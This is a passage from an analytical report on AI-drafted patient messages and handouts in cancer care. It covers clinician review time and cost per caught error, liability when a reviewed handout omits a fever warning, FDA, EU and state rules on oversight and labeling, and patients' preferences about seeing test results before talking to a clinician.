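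A good draft can still score low. One clinician's reply scored only 0.24 when used as the draft for another clinician. The method assumes that clinicians edit a draft until it matches what they would have written. Real editing may be much lighter than the study estimates, partly because many clinicians accept a different reply that seems good enough and partly because they miss problems. The Boston oncologists left most of the drafts' content in place.

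Seegmiller and colleagues did not time anyone, although Shryock (2026), in *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one*, reports a 26% reduction in "editing time." The score also counts deleting a sentence the same as writing one, though a clinician who has read the sentence can delete it in a second or two. Coauthor Sarah Preum warns in Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) that doctors could end up "playing AI janitor." Another coauthor, Timothy Burdick, says in Today's Hospitalist's *Writing patient messages with AI* that a doctor who has to edit 75% of a message may spend more time and energy than if they had written it from scratch.

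### Who can do the reviewing

Oncologists are best placed to judge whether a draft fits the treatment plan, but their time is expensive and scarce. They may also find the drafts less useful. At the Dutch hospital, the oncology department started from the draft in 21% of replies, versus 63% across the nine specialties with enough messages to compare.

In many clinics a nurse already does this work. The outpatient oncology department in *The Effects of an Online Patient Portal* assigned a nurse to read, triage and answer patients' portal messages. Some nurses felt that the role pushed them beyond their scope of practice, the work their license and training allow them to do. "A lot of things that are coming in, we can't address," one said. Even when an AI draft is good, the nurse still has to ask the oncologist if it recommends changing a chemotherapy dose.

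Nurses were the most enthusiastic users of AI-drafted replies to patient messages in a pilot at the University of Colorado's health system. English, Laughlin and colleagues (2024), in *Utility of Artificial Intelligence–Generative Draft Replies to Patient Messages*, surveyed 12 nurses, 14 medical assistants and 43 physicians and advanced practice clinicians. Eleven of the nurses said they could reply faster, compared with half of the medical assistants and fewer than half of the physicians and advanced practice clinicians. Nine nurses also said they could handle more messages without forwarding them, which would save physicians time that isn't counted when only nurses' time is measured.

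The nurses also worried less about mistakes. Eight of the 12 saw minimal risk of giving incorrect information, compared with 12 of the 43 physicians and advanced practice clinicians. The nurses may have received simpler messages, on which the drafts were more accurate, or they may have noticed fewer errors. Gastroenterology nurses at Stanford used 29% of the drafts and liked the tool. The four primary care nurses there used 11%, and those surveyed disliked it. The type of message probably matters as much as the reviewer's profession.

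The eight primary care pharmacists in the Stanford pilot used the drafts most, at 44%, and were very likely to recommend the tool, but their average time per reply increased by 54 seconds. The increase could be due to chance, since there were so few pharmacists and their results varied widely. They may also have checked the drafts more thoroughly. An oncology pharmacist would be a natural reviewer for a text about drug interactions or chemotherapy tablets, but the pilot did not include one.

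The evidence on trained editors is indirect. Transcriptionists removed most of the clinically significant errors in dictated notes, but they had a recording to check against. In the Chinese radiology study, readers who were not physicians caught about half as many errors as the radiologists. An editor might do well at checking dates, phone numbers and required warnings against a list while a clinician reviews the medical advice. None of these studies tested that arrangement on texts for patients.

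The pilots also did not compare how many errors each profession caught, so a hospital cannot tell which reviewer costs the least per error caught. If a nurse's time costs half as much as an oncologist's but the nurse catches half as many errors, the cost per error caught is the same and the nurse misses more errors.

### The price of a caught error

The time clinicians spend on review per serious error caught depends on the quality of the drafts. Suppose a clinic reviews N texts a week, a share p of them contain one serious error each, reviewers catch and correct a share s of these errors, and each review takes t minutes. Review then takes Nt/60 hours a week and catches Nps errors, so clinicians spend t/(60ps) hours per caught error, however many texts they review.

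This example uses assumed numbers. A clinic reviews 200 texts a week, about as many messages as 11 medical oncologists received from patients each week in 2022. Each review takes three minutes, so review takes 10 hours a week in every row of the table. Reviewers catch half of the serious errors, which is close to the catch rate for omissions in the CARE study, though reviews in that study covered much longer documents and took over 11 minutes.

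Editing can also introduce errors. If reviewers edit one text in five and one edit in 100 creates a new serious error, editing adds 0.4 serious errors a week. The last two columns reflect this.

| Drafts with a serious error | Errors caught per week | Hours per caught error | Net errors removed per week | Hours per net error removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 7 | 1.4 | 6.6 | 1.5 |
| 2% | 2 | 5 | 1.6 | 6.3 |
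| 1% | 1 | 10 | 0.6 | 17 |
| 0.5% | 0.5 | 20 | 0.1 | 100 |

As the drafts improve, catching each error takes more clinician time because reviewers must still read the texts that need no correction. With the best drafts in this table, the clinic spends 20 hours for each error caught, or 100 hours for each net error removed after subtracting those that reviewers introduce. Below an error rate of 0.4%, review would add more serious errors than it removed. The exact threshold means little because nobody has measured how often edits to these texts introduce serious errors.

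The example may overstate the benefit of reviewing very good drafts because it keeps the catch rate at 50%, even though rare errors are harder to catch. If reviewers caught only 30% of the errors at an error rate of 0.5%, they would remove 0.3 errors a week and add 0.4. However, reviewers might make fewer edits to better drafts and so introduce fewer errors.

Hurrying reviewers doesn't necessarily reduce the clinician time spent per caught error. If they spend 90 seconds per text instead of three minutes but catch half as many errors, that time stays the same. At an error rate of 7%, the number of original errors that reach patients would rise from 7 to 10.5 a week.

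Reusing a text can greatly reduce review time per patient. If two clinicians each spend 30 minutes checking a handout that 300 patients receive, review takes 12 seconds per patient. Catching an error protects all 300 patients, but they all receive any error the clinicians miss.

Whether catching one error justifies 20 hours of review depends on the harm the error would have caused. Assuming a nurse costs $60 an hour and an oncologist $200, those hours would cost $1,200 or $4,000. That is a modest price for stopping a message that tells a chemotherapy patient with a fever to wait until the next visit. It is harder to justify for a mistake that would cause a few hours of mild discomfort, though that also counts as a serious error.

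Many patients would also be unharmed by an error that reached them, because they would notice the mistake, ignore the advice or call the clinic. If one in ten of the errors caught would otherwise have injured someone, preventing one injury would take 14 hours of review at an error rate of 7% and 200 hours at 0.5%, not counting any errors that editing introduced. The nurse's time would cost about $860 in the first case and $12,000 in the second. Even $12,000 could be worth spending if the injury were an untreated infection that put the patient in intensive care.

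## Who is responsible for a reviewed text

Even a clinic that spends all those hours on review will release some texts with errors. Suppose a language model writes a handout for a woman starting chemotherapy. The handout covers nausea, hair loss and fatigue but omits the instruction to call immediately if her temperature reaches 100.4 °F (38 °C). An oncology nurse approves it. Nine days later, on a Friday evening, the woman has a fever. She rereads the handout, finds nothing about fever and decides to wait for her Monday appointment. By Sunday she is in intensive care with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

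### What each party may answer for

In the United States, a patient harmed this way would usually sue for negligence. The details vary by state, but she generally has to show that someone owed her a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable person in that position would have, and injured her as a result. Proving that the handout contained an error is not enough.

The claim against the nurse would depend on what a careful oncology nurse would have noticed. Fever advice is so basic to chemotherapy that its absence would be hard to defend. The nurse's approval turned a draft that the clinic could still discard into the clinic's own instruction. It also left a record, and the timestamps that researchers use to study review times could show a court that the nurse had the handout open for eight seconds, or that 40 more were waiting.

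The hospital would usually be liable for its employee's negligence at work. It could also be negligent itself, even if the nurse did nothing wrong, for example if it never tested the tool, gave the nurse no list of required warnings or allowed too little time for review. Many American physicians are not hospital employees, however, so the hospital might not automatically be liable for the negligence of an independent oncologist who approved the same handout.

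The patient could also sue the software maker for negligence or under product liability law, which can hold a manufacturer responsible for a defective product without proof of carelessness. American courts have disagreed about whether software counts as a product. The company would probably argue that its instructions tell clinicians to check every text and that the nurse's approval caused the harm. Courts accept a related argument for prescription drugs. Under the learned intermediary doctrine, a manufacturer that adequately warns the physician usually doesn't have to warn the patient.

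The patient's lawyers could reply that one party's foreseeable mistake doesn't usually excuse another's. A company that follows the research on review can foresee a reviewer's mistake, since clinicians in the CARE study missed about half of the omissions even with the source in front of them.

"The software maker" may also be several organizations. One company may have trained the model and another built it into the health record, while hospital staff wrote the prompt. Contracts between these organizations may determine who ultimately pays. At the University of Pennsylvania, the clinicians who approved OncoEducate's handouts were also investigators in the study that developed it.

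In many states a jury can divide fault by percentage, and small changes to the story could move much of it:

| Additional fact | Effect on the case |
|---|---|
| The nurse had a checklist with a line for fever and skipped it | Stronger against the nurse, and against the hospital as employer |
| The clinic expected the nurse to approve 100 handouts an hour | Stronger against the hospital |
| Hospital staff had deleted the section on urgent symptoms from the prompt | Stronger against the hospital |
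| The vendor switched to a new model without telling the hospital | Stronger against the vendor |
| The nurse had told the patient in person to call about any fever, and recorded it | Weaker against everyone, because the omission may not have caused the delay |

A less obvious omission, such as pericarditis missing from a list of radiation side effects, could leave the patient with no one to sue successfully. A nurse who missed it may not have been negligent if careful nurses often overlook such gaps, and the court may still decide that the nurse's approval relieves the software maker of liability.

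### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, calls a person in the nurse's position a "moral crumple zone." A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system can absorb the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and the organizations behind it. One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where much of the blame fell on the operators even though a misleading indicator had made an open valve appear closed.

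The nurse's approval likewise gives an impression of control. But the nurse didn't choose the model, can't see why it left out the fever instruction and doesn't set the workload. If the clinic in the earlier cost example set aside two hours to review its 200 weekly texts, the nurse would have 36 seconds per text, which isn't enough to read an average draft from the Boston study. The clinic could still record all 200 texts as reviewed.

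*Artificial intelligence in oncology* reports that in surveys most oncologists expected to remain responsible for decisions informed by AI, though in one international survey fewer than 30% trusted it to make decisions independently. Oncologists who expect to be held responsible may still think that unfair.

Organizations that represent care providers have asked the US government to put more of the burden on developers. They argue that developers are best equipped to evaluate their own tools (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). In an earlier consultation on how AI devices perform in practice, medical groups said manufacturers should handle reporting, while device companies opposed new requirements, according to Healthcare Dive.

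Providers and developers each want the other to do more of the work, but the providers have a good point about testing. A developer can generate 10,000 handouts and count how many lack a fever instruction, whereas a nurse sees one handout at a time. However, the developer can't know that a particular patient has poor kidney function or that the clinic changed its night phone number last week, so the clinic has to do some checks whatever the developer does.

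The main reply to Elish's argument is that patients need a named person who answers for what they receive. The woman in the example can call the nurse, ask what went wrong and get the handout corrected before another patient relies on it. The nurse has a professional duty to her and a license that can be revoked. Without a named clinician, the patient would have to work out which of several companies to contact, and each could refer her to another. A nurse whose name will appear on the handout may also read it more carefully, although the studies of review discussed earlier did not test this.

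The hospital can make the nurse the patient's named contact for questions without holding the nurse responsible for everything. It can still accept responsibility for the choice of tool and the time allowed for review.

The approval can be more specific. "Approved" suggests that the whole text is correct and complete, which no reviewer can promise at the catch rates measured so far. A nurse can more reasonably promise to have checked the drug names, the schedule and a list of required warnings. It would then be fair to hold the nurse responsible for missing a fever warning that was on the list, while the people who wrote the list would have to explain why it left out any important warning.

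### When drafting software counts as a medical device

US medical device law affects how much the software maker must prove before a nurse sees a draft. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates these devices, which can include software intended to diagnose or treat disease. In 2016 Congress excluded some software that supports clinicians' decisions. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets this exclusion. The guidance is not legally binding, but it describes which products the agency intends to oversee.

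Software must meet four criteria to qualify for the exclusion:

- It does not analyze medical images, or signals such as a heart tracing.
- It works with medical information, such as patient records or clinical guidelines.
- It supports a health professional's judgment without replacing or directing it.
- It lets the professional check the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

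Registered nurses and licensed practical nurses count as health professionals here, but patients and family caregivers do not. Software that gives recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device.

Having a clinician review the model's text before it reaches the patient can therefore take the software outside the FDA's device rules. The clinician's review then replaces some of the evidence the agency could otherwise require from the maker. This makes the crumple-zone problem worse, because the nurse may be reviewing text from a product that no regulator has examined.

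The FDA does not accept every clinician check as sufficient. It recommends that makers explain in plain language how they developed and validated the software, and that the software flag missing patient information. Software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails the last criterion because the clinician is unlikely to have time to check its basis. The agency also cites automation bias, which it says increases when people must act urgently.

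These criteria concern the software's intended use, so a tool designed for unhurried review could apparently meet them even if one hospital gave its nurses 36 seconds per text.

Patient education has a separate route out of the device rules. The FDA's *Examples of Software Functions That Are NOT Medical Devices* includes software for general patient education, even when it selects information to suit the patient. None of the examples mentions language models. Applied to the tools in this field, the two FDA documents give a rough guide, though not a legal ruling:

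| Software | Probable position | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Generator of standard treatment handouts | Not a device | General patient education |
| Tool that gathers medication and follow-up instructions for a clinician preparing discharge papers | Not a device if the clinician can check the basis | Close to one of the FDA's own examples |
| Tool that drafts advice for a nurse on whether a patient's fever can wait | Possibly a device | The decision is time-critical |
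| Portal assistant that explains what a patient's test result means | Possibly a device | It may interpret the result as well as display it |
| Chat assistant that recommends what a patient should do | Device | The recommendation goes to a patient |

Even when software is legally a device, the FDA may choose not to enforce device requirements for functions it considers low-risk. The agency also has no finished policy on generative AI, which writes text or creates images. It asked for comments on the subject in August 2026, but its *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that it does not change policy and is not draft guidance.

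The FDA's discussion paper proposes judging risk on two scales, according to the law firm Covington's summary, *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The first is how far the software goes beyond informing people toward directing them or acting by itself. The second is how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. A chemotherapy handout might rank low on the first scale and high on the second.

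According to Applied Clinical Trials' summary of the proposal, *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), patient-facing tools may need tighter controls because patients are less able to recognize errors. For tools that advise people on seeking care, the FDA is considering the risks of conveying either too little or too much urgency. Too little can delay treatment, while too much can cause anxiety and unnecessary care and, over time, make patients trust the tool less, according to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026). A maker therefore could not solve the problem by adding "go to the emergency room" to every text.

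The FDA also wants the manufacturer of a finished device to evaluate the whole product, including any language model bought from another company. It asks how manufacturers can detect and respond to changes in that model. Such changes matter for liability because an update could remove a warning that earlier versions reliably included.

Covington points out that the paper leaves open the most basic question of which generative AI functions count as devices. Formal guidance could take years. After the paper came out, MedTech Dive reported that no medical device on the US market used generative AI in a regulated way. So for now, the hospital and its reviewers do much of the checking that device regulation might otherwise require of the maker.

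### European rules on oversight and transparency

The European Union's AI Act sets more detailed requirements for human oversight, but only for systems that it classifies as high-risk. Makers of these systems must design them so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, stay alert to automation bias and override the output. An organization that uses such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A hospital that gave its nurse 36 seconds to review each text would have trouble showing that it had met that standard.

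These oversight duties do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026 postponed them, as the National Law Review reports. The dates that matter most for patient texts are now:

| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Measures to give staff a basic understanding of AI | Already applies |
| Telling people that they are interacting with an AI system | August 2, 2026 |
| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on the market in August 2026 | December 2, 2026 |
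| Human oversight and other duties for standalone high-risk systems | December 2, 2027 |
| The same duties for high-risk AI built into products such as medical devices | August 2, 2028 |

The staff training duty may currently be the most useful for reviewers. According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), the duty covers organizations that use AI as well as those that develop it. A hospital could meet part of it by showing nurses examples of omissions by its own tool.

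Many handout generators may fall outside the high-risk rules. Medical software is generally high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside assessment under EU law. Systems for emergency patient triage can also be high-risk, which could matter for a portal that decides which messages are urgent. The European Commission has issued draft guidelines on this classification and on the transparency duties, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

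The transparency duties depend on how the patient receives the text. A chatbot must make clear that it is an AI system unless that is obvious. A patient reading a handout that a nurse has approved is not interacting with the model, so this duty probably does not apply to the handout. The Act also requires disclosure when an organization publishes AI-written text to inform the public about matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. That rule could cover a cancer guide on a hospital's website but probably not a letter to one patient.

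A separate EU law, the revised Product Liability Directive, deals with compensation. It was adopted in 2024, explicitly treats software as a product, and gave member states until December 9, 2026 to put it into national law. Patients harmed by newer software should then have less need to argue that it is a product, but they will still have to show that it was defective and caused their injury.

### What professional guidance asks for

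In October 2025, the European Society for Medical Oncology (ESMO) published its first guidance on language models, *ESMO guidance on the use of Large Language Models in Clinical Practice*, known as ELCAP. Twenty experts developed it by reviewing the literature and then using a Delphi process, in which experts usually rate proposed statements anonymously, see how the group answered, and rate revised versions until enough of them agree. Anonymity makes it harder for a senior member to dominate, but agreement among experts doesn't show that a safeguard works.

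ELCAP, ESMO's guidance on using large language models in oncology, contains 23 consensus statements, according to The ASCO Post's *ESMO Publishes Guidance on Large Language Model Use for Oncology Practice*. ELCAP distinguishes tools for patients, tools for health professionals and background systems in hospital records. Tools for patients should complement professional advice, not replace it, and be part of supervised care pathways.

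Supervision could mean that a clinician watches live conversations, or audits a sample as Hartford HealthCare does, instead of approving every text. The spring 2026 version of Epic's Emmie would be harder to fit into a supervised pathway because the care team could not see the transcripts.

A handout generator doesn't fit neatly into one of the three types, because a clinician operates it but a patient reads the result. ELCAP calls for systematic validation and continuous monitoring of tools for professionals, so a hospital that follows the guidance would test its drafting tool regularly, even if a nurse approves every handout.

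Reviewers also have to allow for gaps in the information the model received. Miriam Koopman, a coauthor of ELCAP, warns in ESMO Daily Reporter's *Harnessing Large Language Models in oncology* that missing data in a health record can lead a model to invent clinical details. Patients who ask incomplete questions can also get misleading answers. ELCAP covers only AI that assists people under human oversight, and leaves systems that act on their own to future guidance.

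The American Society of Clinical Oncology's 2024 principles on AI call for patients and clinicians to know when AI plays a part in care, and for developers to take responsibility for their models. The American Nurses Association's 2022 position statement treats AI as an aid to nurses' judgment and expects nurses to remain accountable for their own practice. Under these principles, both the nurse and the software maker would bear some responsibility in the handout case. Neither document specifies how to divide that responsibility, but such statements can matter in a lawsuit because courts often hear evidence about what a profession expects of its members.

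### Labeling a reviewed text

California ties labeling directly to review. When health facilities, clinics and physicians' offices use generative AI to write to patients about clinical information, the California Legislature's *AB 3030* (2024) requires them to include a notice that AI generated the message and clear instructions for contacting a human. The law does not cover messages about scheduling or billing, according to Morgan Lewis' *California Law Requiring Disclaimers by Healthcare Providers Using GenAI Will Affect Providers* (2024). The state's medical boards have jurisdiction over physicians who violate it. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026) still listed these duties as current law in August 2026.

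Under Section 1339.75 of the California Health and Safety Code, neither requirement applies if a licensed or certified health care provider has "read and reviewed" the message. Legislators added this exemption while amending the bill (Medical Board of California, 2024). It gives clinics a reason to have a clinician read each text, since they can then leave out the notice. But it does not specify how long the review must take or whether the reviewer must open the chart. A nurse who reads a handout quickly and misses the fever instruction has arguably still read and reviewed it.

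In the handout case, a California clinic that sent the patient unreviewed AI-written advice about her own treatment would have to tell her how to reach a human. Oddly, the nurse's approval would exempt the clinic from this requirement, so it could legally leave out the contact instructions as well. Those instructions would not have told her that a fever was urgent, but they might have prompted her to call on Friday night. A clinic can easily avoid this problem by putting its phone number on every text, reviewed or not.

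Texas Senate Bill 1188, passed in 2025, requires practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to review the records it creates and to tell patients that they use it. The law is not about patient handouts, but it treats review and disclosure as separate duties.

Experiments suggest that telling patients AI wrote a reply may lower their satisfaction, even if they like the reply itself. *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages* (Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of members of a patient advisory group at Duke Health in North Carolina. Respondents slightly preferred AI-drafted replies to human-written ones, but were slightly less satisfied when told that AI was the author.

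In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) changed only the stated source of the advice. Participants rated the advice as less reliable and less empathetic, and were less willing to follow it, when the label named AI, even if it also named a physician. A reviewed text would carry a label similar to the one naming both, so responses to that label are more relevant here than responses to AI alone.

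If a cancer patient is less willing to follow advice, that could be dangerous when the advice is to call about a fever. However, participants in both experiments responded to hypothetical situations. A patient who receives a labeled message from her own clinic can ask the nurse about it, and she may trust it because she knows the nurse. The experiments also can't show how she would react if she later learned that a warm, personal message from her oncologist had come mostly from software.

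That possibility is a strong reason to label reviewed texts. Clinicians' edits often leave most of a draft unchanged, so without a label the patient may get a false idea of who wrote it. Readers can't rely on style to tell, since even the Boston oncologists sometimes mistook GPT-4's drafts for a person's work. Knowing that AI was involved could also make a patient more likely to mention something that seems wrong.

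One argument against labeling a reviewed text "AI-generated" is that authorship becomes less clear as clinicians edit more. If a nurse has rewritten nearly every sentence, the label would be as misleading as no label at all. Patients may also stop noticing a label that appears on everything. A clinic might also treat the label as a warning that shifts responsibility to the patient. This would be especially unfair for omissions, because a patient can't be expected to notice that an instruction is missing if she has never heard of it.

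A short label can avoid most of these problems by describing what both the software and the clinician did. It could read, "AI drafted this handout, and an oncology nurse checked it against your treatment plan. Call this number, day or night, if you feel unwell or have a question." The clinic should use that wording only if the nurse checked the handout against the patient's treatment plan and someone answers the phone at night. The handout itself still has to say that a fever is an emergency.

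## What happens when patients read unreviewed text

While an explanation of a scan or biopsy is held for review, the report itself is often already in the portal, and the patient can look up its terms or paste it into a chatbot. The oncologist may not be free for days, so it makes sense to compare an unreviewed explanation with what the patient would otherwise read in the meantime.

In *The diagnosis came before the doctor called*, Reynolds (2026) recalls reading an MRI result on a phone at a stoplight in April 2023. The result contained pages of jargon, followed by the words "clinically significant prostate cancer likely." Reynolds spent two weeks searching online for phrases from the record and questioning friends with medical degrees before meeting an oncologist. The biopsy results also arrived before the doctor had seen them, and Reynolds had three frantic days to prepare questions.

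After a colonoscopy, a doctor told Reynolds in person about a second diagnosis, colorectal cancer. This was no easier than the first, partly because Reynolds didn't know what to ask. Early access had at least given Reynolds time to prepare, though other patients might rather give up that time than spend two weeks guessing.

A patient with a new scan report may have any of these to help make sense of it:

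| Source of explanation | When it is available | What it draws on | Clinician check before reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, only the report | – | – | – |
| Web search | Immediately | General pages | None for this patient |
| General chatbot | Immediately | Whatever the patient types, uploads or connects | None |
| Portal assistant | Immediately | The hospital's record | None |
| Reviewed explanation | After a clinician approves it | The record and the clinician's own knowledge | Yes |

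### What US law allows hospitals to delay

The 21st Century Cures Act, a 2016 federal law, prohibits "information blocking," meaning practices likely to interfere with access to electronic health information. Before the law's rules took effect in April 2021, patients often could not see lab and imaging results until a clinician had a chance to review them (Richwine, Steitz and Everson, 2026, *Patient-Reported Experiences With Viewing and Understanding Test Results in Patient Portals*). Many organizations now post results as soon as they are available.

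The rules have nine exceptions, according to the American College of Physicians' *Things to Know about Information Blocking*. The exception for preventing harm is too narrow to cover a scan report just because it is frightening. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health IT (ONC), the federal office responsible for the rules, explains in *FAQ Topics* (2021) that a hospital cannot use this exception to delay a broad range of results while clinicians check each one. A clinician can withhold a particular result from a particular patient only if withholding it would substantially reduce a risk to someone's life or physical safety.

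Distress alone does not meet that standard. AMGA, an association of medical groups, wants the government to recognize mental and emotional harm too, and to let clinicians hold sensitive results for up to 72 hours. It also wants record systems to include plain-language explanations of results.

Patients can themselves ask a hospital to delay releasing a result. According to ONC's *FAQ Topics* (2022), a hospital that honors such a request is probably not blocking information. The patient and hospital can agree on a period, such as three days, or on a condition, such as the clinician reading the result first. In 2024 the health department proposed a formal exception for patients' preferences, which radiologists supported, but it withdrew the proposal in December 2025, as described in Reed Smith's *The rise and withdrawal of the Requestor Preferences Exception*. Hospitals can still rely on ONC's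 guidance, but it lacks the legal force of a regulation.

Since September 2025, Texas has required a 72-hour delay before the electronic release of pathology and radiology reports that are reasonably likely to show cancer, and of results that may reveal a genetic marker. Kentucky and California allow delays for certain results, according to Reed Smith's *Texas Senate Bill No. 922*. The federal rules do not treat a delay required by law as information blocking, but they apply in full after the 72 hours.

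Hospitals may also have more freedom over notifications than their current practice suggests. Rosenbloom, Steitz and DesRoches (2026), in *A new cancer diagnosis is never good*, argue that the Cures Act removes barriers to information patients request but does not require hospitals to send every result automatically. They favor letting patients control their notifications, because a universal delay would reduce patients' autonomy and could increase the risk of missed follow-up. Hospitals should be careful about selectively holding back results. Pullman & Comley's *The New Information Blocking Rules* agrees that the rules do not require proactive uploading, but warns that a provider that regularly posts results but delays certain types could be considered to be blocking information.

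If a clinician's review of an AI explanation takes until the next afternoon, the patient may spend a night with only the report. Texas is an exception, because a clinician there could use the 72 hours before a biopsy report is released to check a plain-language explanation, then release the two together.

### How many patients see results first

Two research teams analyzed the same 2024 survey by the National Cancer Institute and got different headline figures. Jemar Bather, Zoe Lindenfeld and colleagues published theirs in *JAMA Network Open* in August 2026. According to Rutgers Bloustein School's *Lindenfeld et al. Find Most Patients View Test Results Before the Doctor* (2026), 68.6% of respondents had viewed test results before hearing from their clinician (95% confidence interval, 66.4% to 70.9%). Richwine and colleagues reported 57.6%. The difference comes mainly from whom each team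 counted:

| US adults with a medical test in the past year | Respondents | Saw results before hearing from a clinician |
|---|---|---|
| All | 6,045 | 57.6% |
| Offered online access to their records | 4,982 | 68.6% |
| Used their patient portal in the past year | 4,485 | 76% |

The people who saw their results first rated how well they understood what the results showed and what they meant for their care. In Bather and colleagues' analysis, 34.9% chose "very well," 31.7% "well," 26.8% "fairly well" and 6.6% "poorly." Richwine and colleagues counted only the top two answers as understanding, which gave 66%. The share who had trouble could therefore be a third or one in 15, depending on what people meant by "fairly well." Even one in 15 would be about 8 million US adults, if the survey's weighting is right.

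The ratings don't measure how many people understood their results, because a patient who confidently misread a pathology report would have chosen "very well." People with more digital skills were more likely to report good understanding (77% in the highest quarter, compared with 53% in the lowest), but they may simply be more confident. HealthDay's *More than 2 in 3 patients view test results before their doctor* reports that, in Bather and colleagues' analysis, poor understanding was less common among patients who reported better communication with their clinicians and more common among those who had experienced discrimination in medical care.

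The survey is also a rough guide to cancer care because it covered medical tests in general, and only 302 of the 6,045 respondents in the larger sample had received a cancer diagnosis in the past five years. About 27% of the people invited completed the questionnaire. They responded between March and September 2024, before Oracle's assistant and the conversational version of Epic's Emmie came out, so their answers mostly describe reading results without such help.

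Only 28% of patients said they had been offered a choice about whether to receive results before their clinician could discuss them, while 53% said they had not and 19% didn't know.

### What cancer patients say they want

Patients generally want their results immediately. In an earlier survey, even those with abnormal or potentially worrying results felt this way, its researchers write in *The 21st Century Cures Act requires that patients receive medical results immediately* (The Conversation). Cancer patients seem to feel differently about a new diagnosis.

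The best evidence is *Patient Perspectives on Electronic Communication of Cancer Diagnoses*, a 2026 study led by Sheena Bhalla, an oncologist at UT Southwestern Medical Center in Dallas. In January 2025, the researchers surveyed people who had been diagnosed with cancer there between 2019 and 2023. Of the 2,412 respondents, 75% said they would prefer to learn of a new or recurrent cancer from a clinician and 23% preferred a patient portal, according to AuntMinnie's *Growing number of patients getting cancer diagnosis from portal access*.

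Among the 170 people who had learned of their first cancer from the portal, 54% would choose it again and 42% would rather hear from a clinician. Among those who had first heard from a clinician, only about 20% preferred the portal. People may find portal delivery less upsetting than they expect. The gap may also reflect earlier differences between the groups, since the patients who check their portals most eagerly are the most likely to find a diagnosis there.

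Of those who learned of their cancer from the portal, 59% were alone when they read the result, and 48% then searched the internet. Only 14% discussed the result with their clinical team within a day, 45% within three days and 78% within a week. Under Texas's 72-hour rule, most of these patients would still have read the result before discussing it with their team, unless the deadline made clinicians call sooner.

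Among the 361 respondents who reported a recurrence, 27% learned of it from the portal, compared with 7% for first diagnoses. Some of the first diagnoses came before the federal rules took effect, which probably explains part of the difference.

The survey was done at one center, and only 17% of the people contacted responded. Respondents were more often older, male, white and married than those who did not respond. David Gerber, the senior author, had worked for several years to change how sensitive results reach patients and publicly welcomed the state's delay law, according to the Texas Medical Association's *New Law Allows Physicians to Help Patients Receive Their Medical News*. His advocacy doesn't make the answers wrong, and the finding that over half of the portal group would choose the portal again does little to support delay.

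More importantly for AI-written materials, the answers are about who should break the news of a cancer. They don't show whether a patient who has already opened the report would want an AI explanation beside it or prefer nothing until a clinician calls. UT Southwestern's *Should patients learn they have cancer from an online portal?* (2026) reports that the researchers list plain-language summaries among the possible remedies.

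Other studies suggest that the length of the wait matters a great deal. Cancer Today describes a survey of 418 people, about a quarter of them with a known cancer, who were having imaging tests at two Midwestern institutions. The researchers had them choose between realistic combinations of features, a market research technique called conjoint analysis, instead of asking a single question. The patients did not always prefer instant results when a fuller conversation would follow soon. A few hours of review for an AI-written explanation might therefore bother patients much less than a few days.

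Clinicians may also overestimate how upset patients will be. In *Implications of Patient Portal Transparency in Oncology*, a 2018 interview study, 19 of 35 patients had viewed results or scan reports before speaking with a clinician, and none described shock or extreme distress. Six of the 13 oncologists could describe a specific patient who had become anxious about a recurrence, while most of the others described dangers they expected or colleagues' experiences. One woman whose oncologist had cited her as an example told interviewers she had felt "no stress." With so few patients, though, the study could easily have missed rare cases of severe distress.

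Patients are more cautious about AI than their doctors expect. *Attitudes toward large language model-based Artificial Intelligence systems as an information source* (Moser, Buchecker and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 400 radiotherapy patients in Munich between March 2024 and February 2025. Only 28.7% were interested in using a language model themselves, but 43% supported physicians using one to produce personalized information. Two thirds said they would keep trusting physicians more even as the models improved. In the United States, too, most people are comfortable with AI having a role in their care as long as humans oversee it, according to *Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds* (Thompson, 2026).

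### Assistants inside the portal

Oracle's portal assistant reads the patient's diagnoses, medications, treatment options and lab results directly from the hospital record, so the patient doesn't have to upload anything to an outside service. According to Pennic, the assistant isn't allowed to give medical advice or draw diagnostic conclusions. It can book appointments and uses earlier visits to suggest a suitable clinician.

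Explaining is hard to separate from advising in cancer care. If a scan report mentions a new 6 mm lung nodule, the assistant can explain that a nodule is a small spot, but the patient wants to know whether the cancer is back. A useful answer would depend on the type of cancer, the earlier scans and the treatment so far, and would come close to a diagnosis. If the assistant declines to answer, it avoids a dangerous guess but leaves the patient about as worried as before. Answering one of Oracle's own sample questions, "How am I managing my diabetes?", already takes some judgment.

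A ban on advice also does not prevent mistakes in the explanation. An oversimplified phrase such as "the cancer has not spread" contains no advice or new diagnosis, yet it could lead a patient to skip further treatment. A strict ban would also be dangerous without an exception for emergencies such as a fever during chemotherapy.

No clinician approves the answers from Emmie or Oracle's assistant, and in the spring 2026 version of Emmie, the care team could not see the answers afterwards. If Emmie misstates a tumor's stage, the oncologist may find out only if the patient repeats the error at the next visit.

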